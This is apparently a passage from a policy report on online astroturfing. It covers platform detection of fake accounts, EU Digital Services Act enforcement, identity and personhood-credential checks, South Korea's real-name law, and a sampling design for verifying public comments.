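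A platform that removed all 29,300 accounts automatically might never notice its mistake. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly removed users appeals and wins. The platform would restore 1,980 accounts, less than 7% of those it removed, and could announce that 93% of its removals had stood, even though 68% of all its removals were wrong. Many people will not appeal, because they don't expect an answer or don't think the account is worth the trouble. A platform should therefore measure its errors by investigating a random sample of removals, including those that nobody contested.

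A second check before removal prevents many wrongful removals. If another test had the same error rates and independent errors, 9,025 fake accounts and 396 real ones would fail both, so about 96% of the removals would be right. But two tests based on similar behaviour will often wrongly flag the same residents' association. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as login records, or be done by a trained person. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 29,300 flagged accounts would take nearly 4,900 hours, which a large company has the staff to do.

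If the council votes on the bottle deposit next Tuesday, a resident whose account is wrongly removed and restored three weeks later has lost the chance to take part. Where the evidence is weak, a platform could stop recommending a suspicious cluster's posts until someone has reviewed it. This would still penalize real users, but less than removal would. Coordination detection flags people in groups, so one wrong decision could silence an entire side of a local argument.

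### What platforms remove

Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Meta's rule against it applies to groups that rely mainly on fake accounts to manipulate public debate. Meta can therefore remove Harrow's sockpuppets and leave the residents' association alone, even if its members coordinate closely. But the rule works poorly against paid residents who post under their own names, because their accounts are authentic.

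In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta described removing networks that originated in China, Iran and Romania. The Romanian network had 658 Facebook accounts, many of which posed as local people and commented on posts by politicians and news organisations. Most of the comments got no response from real users, which matches the low engagement described in OpenAI's reports. The removals show that a platform can still find a network of several hundred accounts, but they don't show how many other networks Meta missed.

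Researchers can measure what a platform misses by buying fake activity, because they then know which activity is fake. For *Falling Behind* (2019), the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, spent €300 on likes, comments, views and followers from 16 suppliers. It received more than 54,000 across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four in five were still there. The researchers also reported a sample of the accounts responsible, and more than 95% of those were still active three weeks after being reported.

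The test is old, and platforms may have improved since. It also measured only the cheapest kind of manipulation, so we can infer little from it about carefully run sockpuppets, though those should be harder to find. Enforcement has not shut down the market, since the suppliers that the Cambridge researchers track still sell verified accounts for hundreds of platforms.

Which accounts a platform removes matters more than how many. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) simulated removing accounts from a group of 178 coordinated accounts that had reposted 12 misleading posts. Removing nine well-chosen accounts would have eliminated 18.6% of those reposts and ended all coordinated support for five of the posts. Removing 30 would have eliminated 37.1%. But to choose those accounts, the platform would have had to know in advance which posts were misleading. That approach may not work against a campaign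 opposing a bottle deposit, for example, because its posts may contain only opinions.

### What outsiders can check

Much of this research depends on data that platforms no longer share freely. Twitter began publishing archives of government campaigns in 2018, and the 2026 studies by Silva and Iannucci still rely on operations from that period, mostly from before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter ended free access for researchers. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024 and replaced it with a library for approved researchers. Silva and colleagues say that most platforms' lack of transparency makes it extremely difficult to get data on past and current operations.

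The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to reverse this. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, including fake and automated use of the service. The platforms must also pay for independent audits and reduce the risks they find. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study such risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

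The act also protects people whom a platform removes by mistake. The platform must tell them its reasons and give them at least six months to complain free of charge, and it may not decide complaints by software alone. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also publish indicators of how often their automated moderation makes mistakes. But a figure for all moderation would reveal little about fake accounts, and an overall average could hide a detector that mostly flags one community.

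The Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Two of the reasons are relevant to astroturfing. X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, and it had sold blue ticks that misled users about whether it had verified an account's owner. Larger fines for online shops followed. In July 2026, AliExpress was fined €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest penalty under the act at that point (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Temu was fined €200 million, and the Commission accepted its plan for improvement in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) adds that the plan includes a study of how sellers manipulate Temu's features to promote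 illegal goods.

None of these companies was fined for failing to remove political sockpuppets. The Commission has also made preliminary findings, which companies can still contest, against Meta over scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*) and against TikTok (announced in November 2026). The closest case to astroturfing is an investigation of TikTok that the Commission opened in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of coordinated manipulation. Other subjects have had more attention. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design.

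The act does not make a platform liable for each fake account, so the Commission has to show that the company's efforts as a whole were inadequate. A count of removed accounts is not enough to show this. A regular version of the NATO centre's test would provide better evidence. Every year, the regulator could buy a few thousand fake likes and comments on harmless posts and record how many each platform removed within a week. It could then publish the results alongside the share of real users each platform had removed by mistake.

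## Would proof that each speaker is a real person solve the problem?

If speakers had to prove they were real people, agencies and platforms would have less to investigate. Such proof can expose invented residents and borrowed names, but it can't reveal who paid for a campaign, and the stricter checks shut out some honest people. South Korea required identity checks on its most popular websites for five years, until a court struck the rule down.

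### From an email link to a passport

The simplest check is to email the sender of each letter a link that they have to click. This works well against a vendor that copies people's names and email addresses from a marketing list, because those people will hear about letters they never wrote. But a vendor can open a new email address for each name and click the links itself.

Phone verification has the same weakness. A vendor can buy verification codes in bulk for about 26 cents each in the United States. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that neither email addresses nor phone numbers are scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

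An agency can also look up the name and address on a comment in an official record, such as the electoral roll. This catches invented residents but not forgers who use a real person's name and address. Mailing a code to the address is a better test, since a forger would have to intercept the mail, but it takes days and costs a stamp for every comment. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that agencies could ask for just a ZIP code, because people who fear a data leak may not comment if they have to give more. But anyone can look up a ZIP code, so this would mostly screen out outsiders who answer honestly.

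The next step is to ask for government identification. Online, this often means a photograph of the person holding a driving licence. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could fake such photographs and that criminals could buy real photographs of people holding their passports. Estonia's national identity card, which signs documents cryptographically, is much harder to fake, but its signatures reveal who signed.

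### Proving personhood without giving a name

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed it as a defence against fake accounts and described how it would work in two stages.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to comment on the bottle deposit. In the first stage, enrolment, the shopkeeper gives an issuer evidence that depends on the offline world, such as a passport or a visit in person. The issuer, which could be a government or a private organisation, checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential and then puts one on their phone.

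The second stage comes when the shopkeeper opens the council's comment page. The phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that the shopkeeper holds a valid credential and which reveals nothing else, not even which credential it is. The council also needs to know whether the same person has already commented. In one simple design, the credential contains a secret number *k* that never leaves the phone, and the phone calculates

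*t* = *F*(*k*, *s*),

where *s* is the name of the consultation and *F* is a function that nobody can reverse. A second comment on the same consultation produces the same *t*, so the council can reject it. A comment on another consultation produces a different *t*, and nobody can connect the two, even if the issuer and the council compare their records.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets to speak. But if the council accepts credentials from five issuers, Harrow's vendor can obtain 1,000 comments from 200 people by having each person use five credentials.

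A proof-of-personhood credential doesn't show that the name on a letter is the holder's own, so someone with a valid one could still sign a neighbour's name. It doesn't show that the holder lives in the town either. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that can also confirm details such as age or membership of an institution, and an issuer could perhaps confirm residence in the same way.

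| Check | How a forger gets past it | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Email link | Opens a new address for each name | People who don't use email |
| Text-message code | Buys codes in bulk | People without a phone of their own |
| Address record | Copies real names and addresses | Homeless people, recent movers and anyone missing from the record |
| Government document | Fakes or buys photographs | People who have no documents or are afraid to show them |
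| Personhood credential | Pays people to lend theirs | People without a suitable device, or without the document or scan the issuer demands |

Requiring official identification would exclude many people worldwide. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions.

### Who has a credential so far

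The best-known system is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that about 17.9 million people had signed up, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. Tinder was introducing it in the United States to confirm that profiles belong to real people, and DocuSign was testing it for digital signatures. In October the company added tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

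World ID has three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document, and an iris scan in front of a metal "orb". Each website chooses the level it requires, so a "verified human" may have only taken a selfie.

A market in borrowed identities may already exist. When World was still called Worldcoin, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relayed a report that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had ever worked. The company denied having a problem with black-market scans, though it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. At $30 each, 20,000 identities would cost Harrow $600,000, compared with $5,200 for the phone codes.

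The European Union is building a related tool, a digital identity wallet in which people can store official documents and confirm facts about themselves. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The wallet will be optional, but Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn it could make Europeans easier to track.

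### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea first required identity checks in 2005, on election forums, after rumours and defamation spread during the 2002 presidential campaign. In July 2007 it extended them to all websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, attributes the pressure for this change to a series of celebrity suicides allegedly caused by malicious comments.

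According to Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, the rule covered 37 websites at first, and 153 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors in 2009. Before posting, users had to verify their identity with the 13-digit registration number that every resident has. Websites could still show readers only a nickname, but the authorities could find out who had written a comment.

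Cho and Kim examined political posts on a large portal where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. During the same period of 2006, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%, so the fall was probably not seasonal. The share hardly changed on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

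Posting fell only briefly after the rule took effect. In the first three weeks, the portal's daily posts fell by 16%, from 462 to 388, though the number of people posting stayed about the same. Over six months, posts and participants both increased. Cho and Kim think that political controversies affected participation more than the rule did. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013) also found that participation fell in the short term but not in the long term.

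The rule's effect on politeness is less clear. Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn before the rule. Those who had posted only once that month became less likely to swear again, but the most active users became more likely to. Most large websites already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, so existing users did not have to do anything new. The rule may have worked mainly by reminding people that someone could trace them.

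The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute. Neither study measured sockpuppets or paid comments. South Korea's experience is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of identity checks than of how well they prevent astroturfing.

One of those drawbacks became obvious in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld in South Korea, a country of some 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) lists names, mobile numbers and email addresses among the stolen data. The real-name rule made the breach worse, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, and the government soon announced it would abandon the system. Forgers can also use stolen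 records like these, as LCX did in the net neutrality campaign.

The Constitutional Court ended the rule before the government did. On 23 August 2012, its eight judges ruled unanimously that it violated freedom of expression and people's control over their personal information. According to CYRILLA's case summary, *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the court accepted the aim of preventing illegal posts but thought the government could pursue it in less restrictive ways that burdened fewer users. Lee reported that the judges said fear of punishment discouraged people from expressing dissent. The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012) reported that the judges also saw no evidence that the rule had achieved its goals, and added that people could easily get round it.

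The same court's December 2022 decision, which upheld identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, matters more for public comments. Choi, in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, reports that five judges thought people should take more responsibility for what they write on such boards, because the boards deal with matters of public interest. The other four argued that anonymity needed the most protection there. The man who brought the case had suggested, as a compromise, that boards accept unverified posts and let readers tell them apart from verified ones.

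### A portal for public comments

A council could use that compromise for the bottle deposit. Its online portal would count a named comment only after the named person had confirmed it. The council would send that person the full text and ask whether they agreed to it, whether they wanted to change anything, and whether anyone had paid them or drafted it for them. It would also accept anonymous comments and read them for facts and arguments, but leave them out of any total. Finally, it would contact a random sample of the people who had apparently confirmed, using contact details from another source, such as the electoral roll.

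| Who sends the comment | Confirmation message | Random sample | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper who used a chatbot | Confirms | Confirms again | Yes |
| A forger using a real person's name and email address | The person denies it or ignores it | Not needed | No |
| A forger using a real person's name and a new email address | The forger confirms | The real person denies it, if chosen | Yes, unless the sample exposes it |
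| A forger using an invented resident | The forger confirms | Staff find no such person, if chosen | Yes, unless the sample exposes it |
| A resident whom Harrow paid | Confirms | Confirms again | Yes |
| An anonymous Harrow employee | None | None | No, but officials read it |

The sample can be small, like the 30 names that an advocacy platform might test before it delivers letters. If a share *f* of the confirmed comments are forgeries, the number of replies *n* that gives the council a 95% chance of finding at least one is

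*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

If 10% of the comments are forgeries, this gives 28.4, so the council needs 29 independent replies. It needs 59 if 5% are forgeries and 299 if 1% are. The number hardly depends on the size of the consultation, so 29 replies are about as informative for 20,000 comments as for 1,000.

But emailing 29 people won't be enough. At the response rate South Coast got, the council would have to contact about 1,000 people to get 29 replies, so its staff should follow up with the original 29 by telephone, by post and finally in person.

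Invented residents also never answer. If staff replaced everyone they couldn't reach with another name from the list, they would remove the invented residents from the sample and conclude that there was no problem. They should instead record "no such person at this address" as a result.

If all 29 people confirm their comments, the council can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% are forgeries. In a consultation with 20,000 comments, nearly 2,000 could still be forged. If one person denies sending a comment, the council should look more closely at comments that arrived through the same advocacy platform, but it shouldn't discard the other 19,999.

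Sampling each platform's comments separately from the start would work even better. Suppose a consultation received 20,000 comments, and one platform forged all 1,000 that it submitted. A sample of 29 comments from the whole consultation would miss every forgery 23% of the time, whereas checking any one of that platform's comments would expose a forgery.

### Real people with a hidden sponsor

Harrow's 1,000 paid residents would pass every check in the portal. They exist, live in the town and agreed to their letters, and they would confirm this to a council officer at the door. The actors in New Orleans could have shown their passports at the hearing. A resident would also pass if they signed because a consultant falsely claimed that the deposit would double the price of milk.

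Identity checks make this kind of campaign more expensive. Copying 20,000 names costs almost nothing, but paying 20,000 residents $10 each costs $200,000. Real people can also reveal that they were paid, or a friend may recognise them, as happened in New Orleans. Still, Entergy's consultants had first proposed a campaign costing up to $663,000, so some sponsors could afford to pay real people.

On social media, a real person can also verify an account and then hand it over to software. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify many accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solve. A strict limit on accounts per credential makes this less profitable, because the vendor has to recruit another person for each additional account.

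Verification might even make a paid campaign more convincing. Adler and colleagues expect people to find some statements more credible when they come with a personhood credential. An official who hears that 20,000 verified residents oppose the deposit may not wonder why they all wrote in the same week. The council should therefore call these comments "confirmed", not "independent". It should also publish how many came through an organised campaign and who paid for it. Some paid residents will lie when asked about money in the confirmation message, so the council would still need a sponsor-disclosure rule that applies to Harrow itself.

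### What honest people lose

An identity check can exclude more real comments than forged ones. Suppose a council consultation attracts 2,000 real comments and 200 forged ones. If a passport check stops all the forgeries but deters one real commenter in five, the council loses 400 real comments to keep out 200 forged ones. If an email link deters one in fifty, it loses 40. These rates are invented, but a council could estimate the real ones by counting how many people start a comment and give up at the check.

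The people who give up are unlikely to be typical. They may include a migrant worker without papers, a tenant whose landlord opposes the deposit, or a Harrow employee who supports it and fears losing their job. American courts protect anonymous speech partly because of such risks. Nader Afzalan, an academic who studies technology and public participation, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies could check who people are and then let them comment anonymously. Harrow's managers would not find the employee's name on the council's website, but a hacker might find it in the council's database, or a court might order the council to hand it over. The council can reduce these risks by deleting identity details as soon as it has finished its sample and the time for legal challenges has passed.

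Personhood credentials could protect the employee better, because the council could count the comment once without ever having the employee's name. But Adler and colleagues warn that people may still keep quiet if they don't trust the technology, and that readers may dismiss anyone who chooses not to verify. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create false ones for its own use.

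These credentials are also still too rare for a council to require. World has 1.1 million users in North America, well under 1% of the population, so a town of 50,000 might have a couple of hundred. For now, a council could accept a credential as one way to have an anonymous comment counted, and let people who give their names confirm their comments by email, by post or at the town hall.

Stricter checks make more sense where each signature has a legal effect, as on a petition that can force a referendum. Most consultations are only advisory, so officials can tolerate a few forgeries if they don't treat the total as a vote.
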